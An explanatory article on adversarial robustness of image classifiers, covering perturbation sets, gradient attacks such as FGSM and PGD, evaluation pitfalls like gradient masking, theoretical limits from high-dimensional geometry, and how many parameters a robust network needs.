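# How model class, training and ensembling affect adversarial robustness

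## What are adversarial inputs, and at which stages of learning can robustness be lost?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". An adversarial input is one that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. By 2004, spammers were doing this to text filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In 2013, Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's research groups showed that neural networks have the same weakness. With images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The attacker alters the input to an already trained model and leaves the training data unchanged.

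Robustness, meaning resistance to adversarial inputs, can be lost when someone chooses a model class, when a training procedure uses data to pick one function from that class, or when several trained models are combined. A fix at one of these stages may not help at another.

### Perturbation sets and robust risk

Measuring robustness requires specifying how much an attacker may change an input. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, describe the attacker by a perturbation set U(x), which contains every input the attacker may substitute for x. For images, this set is usually a ball of radius ε around x, whose shape depends on how distance is measured. In an ℓ∞ ball, every pixel value may change by up to ε, independently of the others. In an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum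 of the squared pixel changes) may be at most ε.

The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255. Digital images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so each value may move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 radius is 0.5, with each value running from 0 to 1. Neither ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single value by 0.5, half the brightness range, stays within the ℓ2 ball but falls well outside the ℓ∞ ball.

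For a classifier h and a random input x with correct label y, the ordinary risk and the robust risk are:

ordinary risk: er(h) = P( h(x) ≠ y )

robust risk: R_U(h) = P( h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) )

The two risks agree when U(x) contains only x. Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. The formula assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in U(x), which stops being true for large ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray one.

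### Four ways to end up with a fragile model

The hypothesis class is the set of functions that a model design can represent. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, it contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. The learned model is the function that training returns. An ensemble combines several models into one by voting, averaging their outputs, or picking one of them at random for each input.

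A toy problem with three equally likely points in the plane shows what can go wrong. Two points are crosses, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the third is a circle, at (2, 1). The attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 0.75, so every perturbation set is a square of side 1.5. The squares do not overlap, and one robust classifier labels everything in the vertical strip 1 < x₁ < 3 a circle and everything else a cross.

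*The class contains no robust function.* Suppose the design allows only straight lines. The line x₂ = 0.5 separates the three points, but the attacker can move the crosses to (0, 0.25) and (4, 0.25) and the circle to (2, 0.25). The circle then lies directly between the crosses, and no straight line can separate it from both. Every line misclassifies at least one of the three moved points, so more data or better training cannot help. Mądry and colleagues use a similar picture, in which a line separates points but not the squares around them, to argue that robust classification needs a more complicated boundary.

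*The data do not identify a robust function.* Suppose the design includes vertical strips as well as lines. Five random draws miss the cross at (4, 0) with probability (2/3)⁵, about 13%. If they do, the strips 1 < x₁ < 3 and 1 < x₁ < 3.5 both withstand every allowed shift of every training point, and the sample gives no reason to prefer either. But the wider strip is not robust, because a shift from (4, 0) to (3.25, 0) moves the cross inside it. A few more draws would fix this. Montasser and colleagues cite a harder case from Ludwig Schmidt and others in 2018. With data from two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs a number that grows at least as fast as √d / log d.

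*Training selects another function.* Even with all three points in the sample, standard training may not return a robust function. It minimises average loss on unperturbed data, where the narrow strip and the line x₂ = 0.5 both make zero errors. A procedure that favours simple functions would return the line, and the attacker can push all three points across it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) was early to distinguish the functions a network can represent from the one training finds. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can represent practically any function, including robust ones, but this guarantee does not cover which function a training algorithm will find. Adversarial training, which minimises loss on the worst perturbations that an attack finds, is the main attempt to change which function training selects.

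*The combination fails.* Suppose an ensemble takes a majority vote of the narrow strip and two lines, x₂ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6. Raising a cross by 0.75 fools both lines, and they outvote the strip, which is the only robust member. Real models share mistakes similarly. An adversarial input made for one model tends to fool others, including models with a different architecture or separate training data. This tendency, called transferability, lets an attacker develop attacks on a substitute model without access to the target. It also means that one input can fool the members of an ensemble together.

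| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strip 1 < x₁ < 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Line x₂ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strip 1 < x₁ < 3.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Vote of the narrow strip and two lines | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these four classifiers. Measuring only the robust risk of a finished model also does not show which fault produced it. The line has a robust risk of 1 whether the designer allowed only lines or the training procedure failed to select a good strip that was available.

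A majority vote of several lines can also be robust when no single line is. Suppose one line labels everything to the right of x₁ = 1 a circle, another labels everything to the left of x₁ = 3 a circle, and a third, far above the data, labels all three points and their squares crosses. Their majority vote is exactly the robust strip within those squares, but it lies outside the class of lines. A proper learning rule must return a member of the class, while an improper one may return any function, such as this vote.

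### How attacks search for a bad point

Computing robust risk exactly requires checking every point of every perturbation set, which is infeasible for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches U(x) for a point that the model gets wrong, and count the inputs for which the search fails. In the usual white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's weights. A black-box attacker does not, and either submits inputs and observes the outputs or relies on transferability.

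The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

L is the loss, which is large when the model with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability, and ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. If we treat the loss as linear near x, each pixel contributes separately, and the most damaging allowed change moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the output by ε·m·n, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing the test images this way with ε = 0.25 made one standard network misclassify 89.4% of them.

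A real network is only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

1. Start from a random point x₀ in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside the perturbation set, project it back to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ ball this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.
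4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, perhaps from several random starts.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ).

Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. At ε = 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Any published robust accuracy is an upper estimate, since a better attack can lower it but none can raise it.

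*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and is meant to spare evaluators from tuning them. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and choose their own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it whenever progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. A model counts as robust on an input only if all four attacks fail. Of 49 published models without randomness, 48 were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points and 8 by more than thirty. The measured accuracy under attack of a network by Mądry and colleagues dropped to 44.04%.

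In the title of the AutoAttack paper, "ensemble" refers to a set of attacks run against one model. These attacks make the robustness measurement stricter without changing the model. The term can be confusing because an ensemble of models is the target of an attack.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A gradient attack can also fail because of rounding, which has nothing to do with robustness. When a classifier converts very large raw scores into probabilities, the probability of the predicted class rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that had 79.67% robust accuracy under their PGD variant with cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.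 Another defence had 89.48% robust accuracy under the PGD variant with cross-entropy loss and 0.00% when the variant used a different loss.

Gradient masking hides useful gradients from the attack but leaves the adversarial inputs in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference relied on it, and broke six of them completely and one in part. Some of these defences contained steps with no usable derivative, so the attackers ran the real computation forwards and used a smooth approximation when working backwards. Others used randomness, which makes a single gradient misleading, so the attackers averaged gradients over many random draws. This method is also relevant to ensembles that pick a member at random. A few defences ran long chains of computation in which gradients vanish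 or explode, and the attackers avoided this problem with a change of variables.

The same paper lists five warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

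Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of all five signs does not prove that a model's gradients are unmasked, because the signs do not cover every case of masking. Researchers had come to treat their absence as proof.

An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, is a stricter test, but its strength depends on who designs it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose own papers had attempted adaptive evaluations, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's position, since they offer AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. An AutoAttack figure is decent evidence for an ordinary network after adversarial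 training, but only a starting point for an unusual architecture or a randomised ensemble.

### Attack results and certificates

One successful attack is enough to break a defence, so showing that a defence holds requires proof that no attack can succeed. A certificate proves this for a given input by showing that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. The share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two are occasionally close. Croce and Hein report an MNIST model with 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%, a gap of 0.64 percentage points.

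For large image models the gap is usually much wider. Randomised smoothing, a common certification method, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent answer. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the radii it certifies are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see. The same paper describes adversarial training as still withstanding attacks, but without a proof and with lower ordinary accuracy. So most known figures for the robustness of large models are upper estimates.

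Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack remains the de facto standard, but they want to replace it, mainly because it tests models at a single perturbation bound ε. They instead search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each input, which gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε. The curves of different models can cross, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when they varied ε under ℓ2. They use only white-box gradient attacks, and concede that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

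Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation norm at least as much as on the radius. In tests, the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ had 66.7% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. Under ℓ1, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, the same model had 7.8% at the standard radius of 12.

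## Which model classes contain a robust function at all?

In the toy problem, every straight line was fragile, but a strip, which is outside that class, was robust. A class can also lack a robust function because no function of any kind is robust on the data.

### Linear models

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, and uses its sign as the label. An attacker who adds a change η to the input moves the score by wᵀη. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, coordinate i contributes at most ε|wᵢ|, and the FGSM step of Goodfellow and colleagues reaches all of these maxima together. The largest possible shift is therefore

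ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = ε‖w‖₁

This equals the ε·m·n given earlier, where m is the average size of a weight.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. If every weight in a linear model is 0.05 or −0.05, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25 can move the score by 0.25 × 784 × 0.05 = 9.8. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.25 typically changes the score by only 0.35, because most of the contributions cancel. The attack's effect is 28 times as large, and this factor is the square root of the number of pixels. A linear model can therefore look stable in tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

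Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits and 99% of them after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst allowed change to the input exactly, so no other attack with the same ε would have done better.

They concluded that linear models "lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbation", which is too strong. A linear classifier withstands every allowed change to an input x with label y = ±1 if

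y(wᵀx + b) > ε‖w‖₁

Dividing both sides by ‖w‖₁ turns the left side into the ℓ∞ distance from x to the decision boundary. A robust linear classifier exists whenever some flat boundary has all the data on the correct side and more than ε away. The distance is measured in the norm that limits the attacker, so ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁ for an ℓ2 attacker.

For example, suppose every pixel is below 0.2 in one class of images and above 0.8 in the other. A linear classifier that compares average brightness with 0.5 withstands any ε up to 0.3, however many pixels there are. A robust classifier only needs the sign of its score to stay constant near the training points. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear model cannot be constant near those points and also give different outputs to different points, but this applies to the score itself, not its sign. Their 99% figure describes one trained model,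 and another linear classifier may separate 3s from 7s by a wider margin.

### Networks with a hidden layer

Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the universal approximation theorem, which Kurt Hornik and two colleagues published in 1989, to argue that a network with one hidden layer can represent robust functions. The theorem guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, such as the cube of all possible images, and any tolerance above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. It does not specify how many hidden units are needed or, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned, ensure that training will find such a network.

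The step from approximation to robustness is short. Let A and B be the sets of all inputs in two classes, and let A_ε and B_ε be the same sets enlarged to include every allowed perturbation. Suppose that a continuous function g is at least 1 on A_ε and at most −1 on B_ε. Let f be any function with |f(x) − g(x)| < 1 at every x. Then:

- on A_ε, f(x) > g(x) − 1 ≥ 0;
- on B_ε, f(x) < g(x) + 1 ≤ 0.

The sign of f is correct at every point the attacker can reach, so f has zero robust risk. By the theorem, some network with one hidden layer has this property.

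f may differ from g by almost 1, but this limit applies at every input, so a small average error is not enough. Suppose the inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and f has the wrong sign on intervals of length 0.000001, spaced 0.01 apart. These intervals cover 0.01% of the line, so f is right on 99.99% of evenly spread inputs. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.01 can always reach one of these intervals, so the robust risk is 1.

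Some learning algorithms are proven to be accurate but not guaranteed to produce a robust function. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes a method whose output matches the accuracy of the best robust function but need not be robust itself.

The proof also assumes that g exists. If A_ε and B_ε overlap, g cannot exist, because a point in both regions would need two labels. No classifier can then be robust at both inputs from which an attacker can reach that point.

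### Limits from high-dimensional geometry

A few overlaps would reduce accuracy only slightly, but several theorems from 2018 suggest that in high dimensions the problem could affect nearly every input. The theorems rest on concentration of measure, which a sphere of radius 1 illustrates. In three dimensions, the points within a distance of 0.1 of a hemisphere, including the hemisphere itself, cover 55% of the surface. In 784 dimensions, they cover more than 98%. A hemisphere is the best case for robustness, because an isoperimetric inequality guarantees that any other region covering half the surface expands at least as much.

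Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a limit on all classifiers:

1. Choose a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. At most one class can fail this condition.
2. The rest of the sphere, where the classifier gives other labels, covers at least half.
3. Expanding that remainder by ε covers nearly everything. Only the points still outside it are safe, meaning that the classifier labels them correctly and no change of size ε alters the label.
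4. Let V be the density of the class at its densest point, relative to an even spread over the sphere. The probability that a random member of the class is safe is then at most V times the share of the sphere that is safe.

In n dimensions this gives

P(safe) ≤ V · √(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

A class spread evenly over half of the sphere has V = 2. With n = 784 and ε = 0.1, at most 2.5% of its members are safe under any classifier.

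Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem that has a perfect solution. Their two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A boundary at radius 1.15 separates them and withstands any ℓ2 change smaller than 0.15. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million fresh ones. They then attacked it with changes that kept each point on its own sphere, so the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

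Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and still so close. If a model in n dimensions has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.10. Doubling it would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. The bound does not apply to a model with no errors, and a network whose hidden units square their inputs did reach the perfect solution.

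*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) groups theorems about the limits of robustness by their definition of an adversarial input. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point with a different predicted label, so their limit applies even to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. Other theorems, including the one for concentric spheres, apply only to classifiers that already make some errors.

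Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extended the second kind to many more distributions, including Gaussian clouds. Suppose a classifier has error rate e on a class with noise level σ and n features. Changes to each feature slightly larger than

σ · √( 2 ln(1/e) / n )

fool it with high probability. For a Gaussian cloud with a noise level of 0.3 in each of 784 pixels and an error rate of 1%, the critical value is 0.033, close to the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) reached a similar conclusion for a broad family of spaces, in which an initial error rate of 1 in 100 is enough to rule out robustness.

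### Whether these limits apply to images

All of these theorems assume that the data are spread out, and real images are probably not spread out enough. In the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, a large V cancels the small exponential. For half of a class to be safe at ε = 0.5 on the 784-dimensional sphere, the peak density of the class must be more than 10⁴² times that of a uniform distribution. Such concentration is plausible because a random grid of pixels almost always looks like static, so recognisable digits must occupy a tiny part of the space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves more generally that a robust classifier can exist only if the data put a large probability on a set of small volume.

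Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for images, which lie in a cube instead of on a sphere. The result is strong for ℓ2 changes but weak for ℓ∞ changes, and at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ its simplest form guarantees nothing. Some large sets in the cube do in fact grow little under ℓ∞ changes of this size. For example, the images in which one particular pixel is darker than mid-gray fill half of the cube, and expanding that set by 8/255 in ℓ∞ raises its share only to about 53%.

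Adding pixels does not by itself make robust classification harder. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b, as does the ℓ2 length of the image. In their tests, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits, although the inputs had nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). They attributed this mainly to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes each class less concentrated. They also called their title question, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the attacker, the norm and a data distribution that nobody knows exactly.

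Gilmer and colleagues tested how much more robust MNIST classifiers could be. They constructed an artificial set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from a random digit in ℓ2. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were on average only 1.3 away. The network was therefore much more fragile than its error rate required. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and found that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are fragile. So the theorems are correct, but they do not explain most of the fragility of image models.

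### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, where η is small.

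With d = 900 and η = 0.1, one weak feature reveals almost nothing about the label, but the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.033, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.2 can shift that mean to −0.1y, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate, even under attack, for any ε below 1. It is another example of a linear model with a large margin.

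Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the two kinds of feature and get the best of both. Without an attack, the inputs whose strong feature contradicts their weak ones are mostly the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these cases, so it has to follow the weak features in at least four out of five. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and shift its weak features by 2η toward the wrong class. The shifted inputs have exactly the same distribution as the cases in which the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, and is now wrong each time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with error rate δ has robust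 accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

Preetum Nakkiran later suggested that such conflicts arise because the hypothesis class is too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, support this idea with a theorem about unrestricted classifiers. They compare the classifier with the lowest robust risk to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest ordinary risk. The regions the two assign to a class differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. So for small ε, the most robust classifier need not differ much from the most accurate one.

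Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier, so a richer model class would not help in that example. The two theorems are consistent because Morris and colleagues assume that the data have a continuous density, which the example lacks because one of its features is always +1 or −1. Classifiers whose boundaries are close together can also differ greatly in accuracy if many inputs lie between those boundaries.

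### Measuring the distance between image classes

The example has overlapping classes, since Gaussian noise can produce any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that image classes do not overlap like this. For each image in four datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. If this distance is greater than 2ε, the perturbation sets of radius ε around the two images cannot overlap. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

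| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual ε according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures exclude a handful of images in the last two datasets that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation sets of the training images would not overlap up to ε = 0.106 (27/255), more than three times the usual radius. The MNIST gap is also wide enough for ε = 0.25, the radius at which the logistic regression on 3s and 7s failed.

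Yang and colleagues then showed how to build a robust classifier from such a gap. If two classes A and B are at least 2r apart, define

f(x) = ( dist(x, B) − dist(x, A) ) / 2r

where dist(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest member of A. The sign of f gives the label of the nearer class. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f changes by at most 1/r per unit of movement. In technical terms, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r, and the score cannot jump near the data.

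Rescaling f also gives the function g that the approximation proof needed. Suppose ε < r and an attacker moves a member of A by at most ε. The new point is within ε of A and at least 2r − ε from B, so f is at least (r − ε)/r there. Multiplying f by r/(r − ε) therefore gives a function g that is at least 1 on A_ε and, by the same argument, at most −1 on B_ε. So for any two classes more than 2ε apart, some network with one hidden layer is perfectly accurate and robust.

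The construction uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but in practice only a finite sample is available, and using the sample instead can make the construction fail. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer of two concentric spheres. In high dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3, two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a random point on the inner sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the outer one. The sampled point nearest to an outer point therefore usually has the wrong label, even though the spheres are cleanly separated.

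The measured gaps have a similar weakness because they cover only the images in the datasets, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness on the full distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. This argument reasonably answers the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about less carefully selected images.

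They also added the test images to the training data to check whether standard network designs can represent such a function. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 100% ordinary accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031 on those test images. The best network of the same design trained without the test images had 52.3% accuracy under attack.

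## How large must a model be to contain a robust function?

For any two well-separated classes, there is a network with one hidden layer that classifies them robustly, but it may be far too large to build. Fitting the training points takes the fewest parameters. Fitting them robustly, so that every allowed perturbation of each point also gets the right label, takes more. Being robust on new data, which robust risk measures, can take vastly more.

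Ordinary fitting takes surprisingly few parameters. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of points to which they can assign every possible combination of labels. For networks of ReLU units, which turn a number t into max(0, t), the VC dimension is at most of order p², where p is the number of parameters. Fitting n arbitrarily labelled points therefore takes at least about √n parameters. Gal Vardi and two colleagues showed in 2021 that about √n is also enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and the weights that connect the network to its inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so √n is about 224.

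### Fitting the training points robustly

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how this number grows when a ReLU network must also give the right label throughout an ℓ2 ball of radius μ around each training point. Let s be half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. Balls of radius s around those two points just touch, so μ has to be smaller than s. The robustness ratio

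ρ = μ / s

therefore runs from 0, which is ordinary fitting, to 1. Only the ratio matters, because stretching all the inputs and shrinking the first layer's weights to match changes μ and s but not the number of parameters.

The table gives their bounds for n greater than d, the number of input dimensions. It leaves out constants, logarithms and an extra d for the input weights. "Sometimes necessary" means that at least one dataset of this size needs that many parameters, though others may need fewer.

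| Range of ρ | Range for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 | Always enough | Sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | Up to 0.00000007 | √n | √n |
| 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | Up to 0.0036 | n · d^(1/4) · √ρ, with a small error | √n |
| Above 1/(5√d) | Above 0.0036 | n · d² · ρ⁴ | ρ²d² + √n · min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) |

Robustness requires no extra parameters when ρ is tiny, but a ratio of 7 in 100 million is of no practical use. Based on the ℓ∞ distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the usual radius corresponds to ρ = 0.031/0.106 = 0.29. The comparison is rough because the table is for ℓ2, but at ρ = 0.29 some datasets need at least about 0.8 million parameters, and 3.3 billion are enough for any dataset.

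The term ρ²d² comes from the first hidden layer. Kim and colleagues use a dataset with d points of one label, each with a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and one point of the other label at the origin. Here s is 1/2. A first layer with m units, where m is less than d, responds only to changes in m directions. The part of a point that the layer responds to has an average squared length of m/d over the d points, so for at least one point its length is at most √(m/d). If ρ is larger than this, the attacker can cancel that part by moving the point and the origin by less than ρ/2 each. The network then gives the same output for both moved points, but they need different labels. The layer must therefore have at least ρ²d units, each with d weights.

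The guarantee in the middle row is weaker than the other two. The network there divides the space into cells and labels each one. Because a ReLU network is continuous, its output cannot jump at the edge of a cell, so it makes errors in thin strips that may cross some of the balls. Kim and colleagues can make these strips cover as small a share of each ball as they like, but an attacker needs only one point in a strip, as with the narrow intervals described earlier.

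Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about nd parameters are enough whenever ρ is below 1/2. For CIFAR-10, that is 154 million, well under 3.3 billion. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights, while Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices.

### The universal law of robustness

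Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, also arrived at nd, but they measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant. If a score is 1 at x and its Lipschitz constant is L, its sign cannot change within a distance of 1/L of x. A small L therefore guarantees robustness. Their law has three main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. Even someone who knew the true relation between inputs and labels would have an average squared error of σ² > 0.
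- The class has p parameters of limited size, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of the concentration of measure discussed earlier. For any function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian clouds and spheres, scaled so that inputs have length about 1, satisfy this.

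Suppose a function's mean squared error on n training points is at most σ² − Δ, which is possible only if it has fitted some of the noise. Then with high probability, every such function in the class has

Lip(f) ≥ (Δ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are random and equal to +1 or −1:

1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. By isoperimetry, f cannot be 1 on a large share of the inputs and −1 on another large share. At least one of the two sets has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
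2. To fit the data, f must hit that unlikely set at roughly half of the n points. The probability of this is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. For a class of M functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most M times as large.
4. A class with p bounded parameters is infinite, but a finite grid of parameter values approximates all of it, and for this grid log M is about p. The probability of a fit is therefore about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

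For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 and a network with 1.5 million parameters, √(nd/p) = √(50,000 × 3,072 / 1,500,000) ≈ 10. A Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees that the output keeps its sign only for input changes of up to 0.1, on a scale where two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. Lowering √(nd/p) to 1 would take about 154 million parameters.

Compression does not avoid the size requirement. If training leaves only s of a large network's p weights nonzero, s replaces p in the formula, up to a logarithmic factor.

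Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters can be enough. Their example places a smooth bump of height +1 or −1 on each training point, and each bump falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always further apart than that, so no bump changes the function's value at another training point. Storing the n points and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. The function fits the training data robustly but does not generalize, because a new random point is also almost always more than 1 away from every training point, and the function returns 0 there.

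### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million, far above both parameter counts. But digits probably vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters, a range that includes the 3 million in the experiments.

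For ImageNet, with 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, they guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained ImageNet networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. This suggestion depends almost entirely on the guessed dimension. They also cited a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached.

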